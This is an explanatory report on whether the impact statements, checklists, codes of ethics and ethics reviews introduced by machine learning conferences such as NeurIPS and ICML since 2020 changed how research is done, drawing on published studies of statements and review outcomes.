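# Did safety and ethics requirements at machine learning conferences change how research is done?

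## What conferences began to ask of researchers, and what would count as a change

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn a task from data, such as recognising a face or continuing a sentence. Its researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, whereas most other sciences use journals. In 2020 the organisers of one of those conferences began to require that each paper include a passage on the good and the harm it might do. They also set up a second review of doubtful papers by people who know ethics, policy or fairness. Checklists and written codes followed, other conferences copied them, and most of these measures are still in force in 2026. Recent papers visibly contain text that older papers lacked, but it is much harder to establish whether researchers collect data, run experiments or choose topics differently as a result.

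The mainstream venues are the large conferences that publish ordinary machine learning work, mainly NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their equivalents are ACL and EMNLP for language research and CVPR for computer vision.

### How a paper gets into a conference

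The calendar in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) is typical. Authors uploaded a finished paper by June 5. In July each reviewer, usually another researcher in the field, read four to six papers without knowing who had written them, commented on each and scored it from 1 to 10. Authors then had a week in August to answer the reviews, a step called the rebuttal. The reviewers discussed each paper with an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, finalised the decisions in September. Authors whose papers were accepted delivered a final "camera-ready" version in October.

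The review sequence has changed little. ICML (2026) aims for three reviews per paper, allows no revised upload during the rebuttal, and lets authors adopt or ignore the reviewers' suggestions in the final version of an accepted paper. Authors commonly revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. In 2020 NeurIPS made authors declare any rejection in the previous twelve months and summarise what they had changed since.

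The experiments are over by the time anyone at a conference reads a paper. A requirement at submission can easily change the text, but it can change the experiments only if the authors have time and reason to rerun them. It cannot change the paper's topic, though it may affect how the authors choose their next project.

Conferences have leverage over researchers because acceptance at one of a handful of them counts heavily in hiring and promotion. They are also very large. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) puts submissions to NeurIPS at over 9,400 in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40% a year. Conferences also borrow rules from one another. ICML required its 2022 authors to follow the NeurIPS ethics guidelines, and ICML (2023) based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. This leverage is limited, however, because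 authors may post a paper on a public preprint server before, during or after review, so people can still read a paper that a conference rejects.

### From a proposal to a set of rules

The idea of using peer review against harmful research goes back to March 2018, when twelve computer scientists posted an essay through the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018, archived in 2021), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists promoted the benefits of their work and left out the harms, as if medical researchers reported a treatment without its side effects. They proposed that reviewers use their existing power to insist that papers discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and support the discussion with references. They did not define "reasonable" precisely, but suggested as a first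 threshold that authors address any relevant harm that had drawn significant press coverage.

Hecht and colleagues thought reviewers should not reject a paper because they and its authors expected it to do more harm than good. But a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion, much as a plagiarist does. They were stricter about grant proposals, since taxpayers should not fund work that hurts them. They expected researchers to respond by building different things. For example, a researcher designing a new system for farming out small online jobs would ideally engineer it so that it does not push pay down, or else name the wage laws it needs. They presented all this as a hypothesis. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that was better than saying nothing.

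NeurIPS took up the suggestion two years later. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required a broader impact statement covering "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", including both positive and negative outcomes. A separate clause allowed the conference to reject work on ethical grounds, regardless of scientific quality, if the work reinforced unfair bias or had harm as its primary purpose. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) promised that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. It also referred authors to the essay by Hecht and colleagues for motivation, and offered a ready-made sentence for purely theoretical papers, stating that the work had no foreseeable consequence for society. Reviewers recorded separately whether the statement was adequate and whether the paper raised ethical concerns.

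In February 2020 the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, told a reporter that the norms were "not yet well established", according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). Littman expected the statements to appear only in final versions, but authors had to include them at submission. The same article describes the first disagreement over the rule. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher, predicted that it would trivialise important issues, while Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, called it a step in the right direction.

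For the pilot ethics review, the program chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who saw a paper only if a technical reviewer had flagged it for ethics and its technical reviews were strong. The chairs rejected a few papers and accepted a few others on the condition that the authors make stated changes. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computational complexity blog, quotes the chairs' account and raises the concern that, without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether a paper was rejected for misconduct or because reviewers disliked its question.

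In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a paper checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper. They could also answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, and the conference told reviewers to reward candour about limitations. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the checklist into the document template so that authors would see it while writing. The discussion of harms now had to share the page limit with technical material, although the chairs extended the limit by a page. Reviewers and authors also received written ethics criteria. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that no such criteria had been public before.

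Conferences on language took similar steps at about the same time. NAACL 2021, the North American conference in the ACL family, gave its technical reviewers a set of ethics questions and sent the papers they flagged to an ethics committee. According to the conference's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of the conditions it then imposed included clarifying how a study had handled its human subjects. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) note in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that ICLR and CVPR had also taken steps to set ethical expectations by then.

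In 2022, NeurIPS added a provisional code of ethics and a list of deprecated datasets (datasets whose creators have withdrawn them or advised against their use). It adopted the full Code of Ethics in April 2023. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* repeated a line from Hecht and colleagues (2018), that researchers can no longer simply assume a net positive impact. By 2024, ICML required its own separate impact statement.

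### The rules in force in 2026

At NeurIPS, authors must complete the checklist and comply with the Code, though a section titled "broader impacts" is optional. Under the Code, as printed in the conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate and should stop using withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Penalties can go as far as revoking a paper's publication. Ethics reviewers can only advise, but the program chairs may reject a paper in extreme cases.

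ICML still requires an impact statement but has made it easy to write. Where the implications are well established, ICML (2026) lets authors copy two stock sentences, which end with the statement that there are consequences "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warn that the stock text will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper. But pasting it in fully satisfies the rule, so ICML permits box-ticking, or meeting a requirement in form with no effect on the work. The share of ICML papers with an impact statement therefore measures only compliance.

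The conferences use "safety" broadly. In 2020 NeurIPS listed "AI Safety; Fairness and Accountability; Privacy" as a single subject area, and ICML in 2026 groups safety with reliability, fairness, privacy and robustness. The NeurIPS Code has separate headings for safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. Under the safety heading, authors should consider whether people could use the technology to injure or kill, and whether its side effects could do so. No heading mentions loss of control over very capable systems, the danger that most occupies researchers on advanced AI. An author could raise it under safety or security, but under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors need not comprehensively address speculative uses of general-purpose methods, and this exemption would probably cover many arguments about advanced AI. The evidence mixes these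 concerns because the rules do, so a finding about "safety and ethics" may rest entirely on privacy or biased data.

### What the organisers wanted, and what critics expected

The organisers' stated aims were modest at first. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They wanted to prompt reflection, so they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those with no prospect of acceptance. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) likewise described reviews that were "not designed to be punitive or exclusionary", and NeurIPS (2026) still tells prospective ethics reviewers that the process is not disciplinary. The Code of Ethics was more ambitious. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) argued that practical improvements to research practice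 can often reduce harm, and gave better documentation and more purposeful release of models and datasets as examples. A rule that made authors reflect without changing their research practice could therefore meet the 2021 aim but not the 2023 one.

This vagueness about purpose was one of the main complaints in the fullest early analysis, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, by Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021). They could not tell whether NeurIPS meant to raise awareness, anticipate consequences or catch unethical work, and pointed out that nobody can check whether a measure meets its aims until someone states them.

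They saw four possible benefits. Researchers know their own methods well, so they might anticipate uses and failures that others would miss. Researchers or policymakers who were warned of a risk might develop a mitigation or change the direction of a project. The habit of reflection might lead a generation of researchers to steer their work towards social benefit. And a large body of statements would show where researchers agree about risks, which would help them coordinate with other disciplines and with governments.

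They also listed six dangers. The statements might be uninformative or biased. They might trivialise ethics by suggesting that a computer scientist can predict an algorithm's social effects in a paragraph. Authors might come to resent the subject, or readers might be falsely reassured when a statement left out risks. The requirement might send the wrong signal, for example that ethics is a tick-box exercise for the end of a project or a matter for individual authors alone. Finally, the community might split along political or institutional lines.

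Some of these doubts had evidence behind them. Prunkl and colleagues cited a pilot by Owen and Goldberg in which a British research funder made nanoscience applicants list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Applicants said in interviews that they felt unqualified for the task; those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. Timing was another reason for doubt. Conferences review research after it is finished, while funders and university institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, review it before it begins.

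Other predictions were more about the field than about individual papers. In a 2020 forum thread, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, one commenter thought the worst outcome would be "extra fluff sections" and hoped the rule would slowly make safety research more respectable. That could happen even if the statements themselves were very poor.

### Four levels of change

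A requirement might change a paper's wording, the research procedure, the method or the agenda. Suppose a team submits a paper on generating realistic faces, using a model trained on photographs that the dataset's creator has since withdrawn. If the team only adds a paragraph about fake identities, the wording has changed. If it releases the model only to people who apply and accept conditions, known as gated access, the procedure has changed. Procedure also includes consent, pay and approval by a review board. If the team retrains the model on other photographs and reruns the experiments, the method has changed. The agenda changes if the team gives up generating faces to work on detecting forgeries, or if fewer teams take up face generation.

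The current rules address all four levels, but very unevenly. Most checklist questions concern what authors disclose. The minimum wage rule concerns procedure, the bar on withdrawn datasets concerns method, and the refusal of weapons research is one of the few provisions that concern the agenda. Agendas can also shift without any requirement, for instance through the AI safety workshops that the same conferences host. A response at a deeper level is not always better, since an honest sentence may be enough for a proof about optimisation.

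### What would have happened anyway

If researchers did begin to release models more cautiously after 2020, crediting the conferences would require knowing what the same researchers would have done without the requirements. That is hard to establish because much else changed in the same period. Large language models went from a research topic to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Laws changed too, and ICML's ethics page now lists practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, so an author who avoids one of them may be complying with the law. Some cautious habits are older than the rules; OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Public concern may even have produced the rules, since Raji suggested to VentureBeat that NeurIPS was reacting to ethically questionable papers from the year before. If so, the same concern could have changed researchers' behaviour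 even without the requirements.

The usual solution is to compare people under a rule with similar people who are not. That is difficult here because conferences copy one another, so a researcher who submitted to ICML in 2022 was already under NeurIPS's guidelines. The requirements also had influence outside the conferences. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. This is evidence of an effect, but a comparison between venues would miss part of it. Applying the requirement to a random selection of authors would have answered much of the question. NeurIPS does run randomised experiments on its reviewing, but in 2020 it imposed the impact statement on every author at once.

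The fall in ethics flags at NeurIPS in 2023 is hard to interpret because the rules for flagging changed that year. The share of submissions with a flag fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. The chairs of the ethics review took this, along with a fall in flags on dataset papers, to mean that the field was taking ethics more seriously (NeurIPS, 2023). They may have been right, but 80 of the 362 main-track flags in 2022 named no area of concern, and in 2023 reviewers had to name one. Counting only flags with a stated area, the rate rose from about 2.7% to 3.2% of main-track submissions. That comparison is also unreliable, because reviewers who are required to give a reason will usually find one.

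## What authors wrote in their impact statements

NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in every paper it accepted in 2020, so that year's proceedings contain nearly two thousand papers that discuss the consequences of their authors' work. A year later the conference dropped the separate section, and researchers could count how many authors still discussed consequences without it.

### The statements of 2020

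Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. NeurIPS had allowed authors to write that a statement was not applicable if their work was theoretical, so the team first counted these opt-outs. They treated anything over 60 words as an attempt at an impact statement and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They labelled 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs, including 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous. The rate could be between about 7% and 11%, depending on how one reads the ambiguous statements. The 60-word rule is also generous, since it counts a long paragraph about a method's technical merits as an attempt.

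How often papers opted out of the statement depended heavily on their subject. A quarter of theory papers and nearly as many optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of applied papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The theory figure is more encouraging than it looks, because the conference had told these authors that they could skip the statement and three quarters of them still wrote something.

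Most statements were short, with a mean of 169 words (about seven sentences) and a median of 138. The shortest was just "Not applicable". NeurIPS may have set the typical length by giving authors a 191-word example. Statements averaged 265 words in papers on health but only 166 in papers on computer vision, whose uses include surveillance. However, length is a poor measure of how much thought went into a statement. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 in papers with Chinese affiliations, but Ashurst and colleagues point out that the gap may partly reflect the effort of writing in English.

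The team counted synonyms to see whether authors emphasised benefits over harms. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared in 60% of statements and synonyms of "limitation" in 37%. The team call this a crude proxy. It would miss a claim that a method could help hospitals, for example, because none of those words are on the list. The count therefore probably understates the tilt towards benefits, although it could miss harms in the same way.

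Authors may have emphasized benefits partly because they misunderstood the requirement. Research funders also ask for "broader impacts", often in wording that invites applicants to advertise benefits. Authors disagreed about what NeurIPS wanted. Some wrote only about effects on their technical field, some only about effects within the next six months, and some about reproducibility. Others worked through the four bullet points in the template. The statements didn't have to meet any standard of quality, so it made sense for authors close to the deadline to write a short, positive paragraph.

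### Which consequences they named

Reading impact statements can show whether an author who mentions privacy has said anything about it, which word counts can't. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) put the same year's papers in random order, read the statements one by one and sorted passages into themes. They stopped at 300 statements, when reading more added little. One of them coded the passages and the others met periodically to check the categories, so another team might get somewhat different counts.

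The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). One in ten discussed the environment. About 6% mentioned jobs and working life, and about 6% mentioned fake images, misinformation or other effects on the media.

Efficiency topped the list of social consequences, but not all authors connected it to society. Some argued, for example, that cheaper training uses less energy or lets poorer laboratories take part, while others wrote only that their method was faster. The 24% figure for bias includes authors who meant discrimination against groups of people and authors who meant a statistical error in an estimate, and in several statements the coders could not tell which they meant. The share who discussed discrimination must therefore be below 24%.

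Authors wrote about safety mostly in the everyday engineering sense. Ashurst and colleagues counted 202 uses of the word in their full set of statements, about half as many as for "privacy". A fifth of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read contained advice on safe or effective use, such as checking a model's assumptions before relying on it or keeping a person in the loop. They do not report loss of control over advanced systems as a theme.

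Authors who mentioned harm often did so last, in a caveat after a long description of benefits. In one paper on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by reward, the caveat was that any such method might have military uses and that this work was "no exception". Other authors blamed possible harm on a hypothetical malicious user. Some said their work had no negative effects.

Still, the 2020 requirement clearly changed what authors wrote, adding discussion of benefits and harms to society that had rarely appeared in papers before. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their results with a study of influential machine learning papers by Birhane and colleagues, which found open discussion of such effects "extremely rare". Influential papers are not a random sample of earlier work, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

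### What happened when the statement became optional

Far fewer papers discussed impact after the rule lapsed, which suggests that most authors had not acquired a habit in 2020. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found discussions of impact in 768 papers from the 2021 proceedings, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had included a real attempt. Authors who continued wrote roughly as much as before, with a median of 113 words in the main text.

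This fall suggests that most authors in 2020 wrote a statement because they had to. But the two figures measure different things, which exaggerates the fall in some ways and understates it in others.

Discussions were harder to find in 2021 because authors could put them anywhere in the paper. Liu and colleagues searched papers and appendices for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and took the text from the first match to the next heading. This search would miss a paper that discussed surveillance, for example, without using any of the phrases. To check for such cases, the team read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of impact. With so small a sample, that result is statistically compatible with up to about 22% of the unmatched papers containing a discussion, which would raise the overall share of papers with one from a third to just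 under half.

The search could also overcount statements. An author who wrote that the work had no consequences counted as opting out in 2020, but in 2021 the same sentence usually contained one of the key phrases and so counted as a statement. The team read a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements and found 18 in which the authors said that theoretical work has no impact on society.

NeurIPS had also changed the question to ask only about negative impacts, so an author who saw none had less reason to write anything. The discussion now also had to fit within the page limit.

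Authors were still prompted to consider negative impacts, even though the statement was optional. The new paper checklist asked every author whether the paper discussed them. The 2021 review form, reproduced in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), required reviewers to say whether the authors had adequately addressed the limitations and negative impact of their work. Some of the 768 statements were surely written with that question in mind. Without any prompting, probably fewer than a third of authors would have written one.

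Even with the most generous correction, more than half of the 2021 papers did not discuss impact, so one year of required statements did not make such discussion a general habit. It may have become a habit for a minority, since a third of papers is still far above the share that Birhane and colleagues' findings suggest for earlier papers. But the data cannot distinguish a habit learned in 2020 from a response to the 2021 checklist. Following the same authors from one year to the next would have been a better test.

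### What the 2021 authors proposed to do about harm

One might expect the remaining third to be more motivated and to write better statements. NeurIPS had also given them more guidance, including examples of harm and a request to discuss ways to reduce it.

The sample studied by Liu and colleagues shows little sign of this. Authors discussed positive impacts in 36% of the statements, although the conference had asked for negative ones. Most of these authors also mentioned some harms, and only two explicitly claimed that the benefits outweighed them. Authors attributed harm to malicious users in 14% of statements and to people using the method outside its proper setting in 18%. These explanations may well be true, but they place the problem with people other than the researchers.

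Many authors also left it to others to prevent harm. They urged practitioners to use "caution" without saying how, or deferred the matter to future work. Another common argument was that a paper only shares the known problems of its subfield. In a paper on clustering, for instance, the authors accepted that clustering methods can have problems with fairness and privacy, but did not expect their own research to add new ones. This argument is fair for any single paper, but if every author in a subfield makes it, nobody deals with the problems.

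Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and some proposals were too vague to act on. One team wrote that people should make sure not to use their method for anything with a negative social impact. Other proposals were concrete. Another team worried that AI systems might not share human values, and suggested using data on human preferences to adjust trained agents before release.

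In five papers (2.2%), the authors had carried out the measure they described. These five matter most for the question of whether research changed, because they report a change in method. In the example that Liu and colleagues give, the authors named the environmental impact of training large models as a harm, and offered an approximation that needs much less computation as mitigation. Faster algorithms are a standard research goal, and people publish them whether or not anyone asks about the environment, so these authors may only have described their existing contribution in the terms that the conference had asked for.

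### Statements since 2021

The same split between compulsory and optional statements appears in a neighbouring field, music information retrieval. In 2024, the ISMIR conference offered authors an extra page for ethics that did not count towards their word limit. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) found that 37 of the 133 papers used it. Six of the 37 stated only that a review board had approved the study, and two more did not discuss consequences either. The remaining 29 papers, 22% of the total, discussed possible harm.

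NIME, a conference on new musical interfaces, makes the statement compulsory. Of its 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks, 49 had one. Most authors kept closely to the wording of the guidelines, which cover funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and few went further.

| Papers | Rule | Papers with a statement | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
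| NeurIPS 2020 | Compulsory, "not applicable" allowed | 1,713 of 1,898 (90%) | Ashurst and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional, with a checklist question | 768 of 2,334 (33%) | Liu and colleagues |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 37 of 133 (28%) | Barnett and colleagues |
| NIME 2024–25, AI-related papers | Compulsory | 49 of 50 (98%) | Barnett and colleagues |

NeurIPS and ISMIR are different communities with different rules, so the close match between their figures when statements were optional may be a coincidence. But the ISMIR figure is evidence against blaming the fall at NeurIPS on lack of space, because most ISMIR authors wrote no statement even though it didn't count toward the page limit.

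Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had some kind of ethics statement, and none of the 25 mentioned the environment. Only two of the statements mentioned copyright infringement, whereas it was the most common worry at ISMIR, where it appeared in 13 of the 29 substantive statements. The team suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging copyright problems in print. One paper's authors had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used their statement to argue that this was legal. Another paper, on a system trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs, had no statement. If the team are right, authors are least willing to write about harms that expose their employer to a lawsuit, which would make impact statements a poor way to find those harms.

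ICML requires an impact statement, but authors with nothing to highlight can use the stock text. Jessica Hullman, who co-authored the studies by Nanayakkara and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, quoted the version then in use in an early 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. She remarked that the text was what one would expect authors to be thinking without any requirement.

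The stock text is not meant for every paper. ICML's *Publication Ethics* rules for 2025 required authors to identify risks directly connected to their methods or data and to explain their decisions. Anyone using a dataset with copyrighted material had to address that in the impact statement. Because the stock wording is fixed, its use would be easy to count. That count would give a clearer opt-out rate than the one for NeurIPS in 2020, which depended on judging ambiguous sentences by hand.

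NeurIPS still uses the checklist, and authors now justify each answer in a sentence or two. Three examples from preprints with a NeurIPS checklist show how differently authors write these justifications, but not how common each kind of answer is.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) answered "Yes" when asked whether their paper, *Scaling RL to Long Videos*, discusses positive and negative impacts. Their justification largely repeats the question, adding that this applies especially to applications with limited resources. They did not tell reviewers where to find the discussion.

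Li, Liang and Raj (2026) answered "No" on the form at the back of *MLE Agents*. They work at Meta and had built AI agents that rewrite and retrain the model behind a search service with over a billion requests a day. In their justification, they listed risks that the paper does not yet discuss as concretely as the benefits, including unsafe changes to the model, badly specified rewards and unequal effects on users. The answer is candid, but they could evidently name the main risks of their system, and they did so on the form instead of discussing them in the text.

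In the checklist for *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on using language models in peer review, the authors answer "Yes" to one question and warn that people could game their system by manufacturing citations or rely too much on automated scores. They recommend human oversight. In their answer to the previous question, however, they wrote that they had identified no negative societal impacts. The later question may have prompted them to consider risks that the earlier one had not, or no one may have compared the two answers.

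### Whether writing made authors think

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, had the longest impact statement of 2020, at 4,337 words. Defenders of the requirement can cite it as an exceptional example, since it covers misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some authors contributed mainly to this analysis, and the paper lists by name those who worked on threats and on fairness. The paper also won one of the conference's best paper awards, so the long discussion of harm evidently did not count against it.

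The GPT-3 paper is weaker evidence that the rule prompted reflection. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 out of concern about misuse, when NeurIPS had no such rule. It already employed people to study misuse and would probably have had them study it for GPT-3 anyway. The requirement did help by giving that work a place in the paper and, in 2020, unlimited space, but it helped authors who were already thinking about the problem.

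The more ordinary statements may be better evidence. Three quarters of theory authors wrote a statement even though they could have skipped it, and it is hard to write even seven sentences about consequences without thinking about them at least briefly. In a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, though, the vast majority of authors spent under two hours on the statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues infer that most wrote it at the end of the project, because they described impacts as if looking back on finished work. NeurIPS had announced the rule when much of the research was already well advanced, so the 2020 statements could hardly have changed the experiments they accompanied.

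Liu and colleagues worry that authors who write, year after year, that harm depends on malicious users or careless practitioners may come to believe it more firmly. Writing the statements would then weaken the sense of responsibility it was supposed to build. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect, but their conjecture fits what many authors wrote.

Hullman's blog post proposes that authors discuss impact in the related work section, where they already compare their paper with earlier research, and that they be required to cite existing critical scholarship. Hecht and colleagues had asked for references in 2018, but few later rules insisted on them. Hullman gives several reasons. Machine learning researchers have little training in social questions, and it is inconsistent to say that consequences are hard to foresee yet expect a newcomer to describe them well in a paragraph. Outside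 critics have less reason than a paper's authors to say as little as possible. Researchers also know what happens if they leave out a relevant citation, but it is unclear to them how impact statements are used in reviewing. Finally, many researchers write the related work section early, when they might still adjust the project, though Hullman was less confident about this point.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the existing rules assume instead that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harm before anyone deploys their work. Hullman accepted that authors know the details better than most critics, but thought this did not make up for their incentives and lack of training.

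A commenter on the post objected that, as the deadline approached, authors would cite any critical paper they could find, whatever its quality. The first critique of each technique would keep being cited while better ones went unread, and genuinely new research might have no critique to cite. The commenter thought empty statements at least did no harm beyond wasting time. They considered it sensible to assume by default that the statements have no effect, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS authors omit them, then comparing the ethics of the two groups' work a year later. Hullman replied that the post was not a defence of the requirement, whose current value seemed doubtful, and that the new format could be useful for the minority of technologies with serious risks.

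The objection about citations seems right for routine papers, where compulsory references would soon become boilerplate. It is weaker for a paper on a topic like face recognition, where the critical literature is large and a reviewer could tell whether the authors had engaged with it. Hullman's claim that authors would write better statements if they had to cite sources is also easy to test, and easier than any claim about their later conduct.

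### From text to conduct

What authors write is better evidence of what they did when the question is narrow. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) tracks what authors disclosed when their research used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Few NeurIPS papers of this kind disclosed anything about research ethics in 2018 and 2019. In 2020, the year of the impact statement, 18% discussed institutional board review and 12% disclosed what the workers earned. The 2021 checklist included explicit questions about both. Disclosure of pay then rose sharply, but the other disclosures did not increase significantly.

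ICLR offers a rough comparison. None of its 41 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 and 2019 mentioned any of these matters. The conference then adopted a code of ethics that required fewer specific disclosures, and such disclosures remained very rare. Some authors seem to report pay only when asked directly.

Readers can compare a disclosed wage with the legal minimum to judge how a team treated people, but they cannot tell from it whether the team paid more because NeurIPS would ask. The team may have paid the same in 2019 and not mentioned it. Approval by a review board is even weaker evidence of the rule's effect, since researchers normally obtain it before they collect any data. Many who reported approval in June 2020 must have applied before NeurIPS announced the requirement that February.

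*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics at computer security conferences, warns that the number of papers mentioning ethics can rise over several years without any shift in the community, because subfields that have always discussed it are growing. The same could happen at NeurIPS if applied work on language or health grew faster than optimisation theory. Counting papers within a single subject would avoid this problem. The length of a statement is also now a poor sign of effort, because a language model can produce a fluent page on the risks of any method in seconds.

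A statement that mentions no change to the research is just as hard to interpret, because the team may have dropped a dangerous experiment or withheld a model without saying so. The proceedings also contain only finished, accepted papers. If an author began a statement, concluded that the project was too harmful and abandoned it, there would be no published statement to count, so a study of statements misses the largest effect the rule could have had. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend interviewing researchers about whether writing a statement influenced their next questions, and checking whether concerns raised in one year's statements appear in the following years' research.

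## What ethics reviewers flagged, and what conferences did about it

In ethics review, outside experts read the paper and ask for changes, and the conference can refuse to publish it until the authors make them. Authors wrote their impact statements with little supervision, so any direct effect of the rules on research is most likely to show up in ethics review. Conferences have published figures on ethics review since 2020, but less about outcomes in recent years.

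### From flag to decision

The 2021 NeurIPS process is the best documented. A technical reviewer who saw an ethical problem ticked a box on the review form and could name the kind of expertise the paper needed, such as privacy or law. An area chair could also flag a paper. According to Bengio and colleagues, an algorithm then matched each flagged paper with two of the 105 ethics reviewers, who had four or five papers each. The ethics reviewers recorded whether they saw an ethical issue, whether the authors had acknowledged it and what the authors should do about it.

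The organisers could assign ethics reviewers only after the technical reviews were in. Authors therefore learned of a flag while writing their rebuttal and received the ethics reviews during the discussion that followed, when they already knew their scores. The area chair weighed the ethics reviews together with the technical ones. The few serious cases went to the program chairs and the ethics review chairs, who could accept the paper, reject it or accept it conditionally. Liu and colleagues point out that requested changes were verified before acceptance only in the conditional cases.

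ICLR ran a narrower process in 2023. According to ICLR's account, its five program chairs first screened all 190 flagged papers. They did not send a paper on a potentially biased language model to the ethics committee, for example, unless someone had deployed the model or the harm was immediate. The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail and gave priority to those with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. NeurIPS had dropped that kind of filter in 2021.

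### The record by year

In the 2020 pilot, 13 papers had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. The NeurIPS program chairs, in an account quoted in *The Ethics Board*, say they rejected four of them and accepted seven conditionally. Some of the seven needed a clearer discussion of risks, and others needed changes to the research, such as removing a problematic dataset.

The chairs attribute the four rejections to "ethical considerations", and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections on ethical grounds. NeurIPS had reserved the power to reject papers solely on those grounds in its 2020 call for papers. Liu and colleagues, however, write that it could not do so until 2021. They may have been thinking of a narrower promise, recorded by Prunkl and colleagues, that NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its impact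 statement. The chairs made the decisions, so their account is the better evidence.

In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. A separate datasets track joined the process late. Its reviewers flagged ten papers, and the track rejected one of them partly on ethical grounds.

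The chairs intervened in a much smaller share of cases in 2021 than in 2020. Roughly 43 flagged papers in the main track were good enough on technical grounds, including about 42 that were accepted and one that the chairs rejected. Ethics affected the decision on nine of these, compared with 11 of 13 the year before. The nine papers made up about 0.1% of submissions. The conference had started examining many more papers, some of which presumably had milder problems, and had said that the process was meant to educate.

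NeurIPS has published less about outcomes since then. Luccioni and colleagues describe the 2022 results in detail only for the dataset track, where 31 of 81 flagged papers had ethical issues. They rated two cases minor, 25 serious and four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the final decision to the track's chairs. For 2023, NeurIPS reported 502 flagged papers without saying what happened to them. Its 2024 fact sheet lists 958 flagged papers, or 5.48% of submissions, and also gives no outcomes.

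The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers but not how many papers they examined. The program chairs' account, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), does not discuss ethics review. It does mention 11 cases in which the conference reversed decisions on papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. That is more papers than NeurIPS reported rejecting on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 combined.

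ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can count the ethics flags. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Much of the increase is due to ICLR's several-fold growth over those years. In 2023 the chairs rejected no papers on ethical grounds alone. They accepted five flagged papers conditionally, and either accepted the others after the authors clarified matters or rejected them on technical merit.

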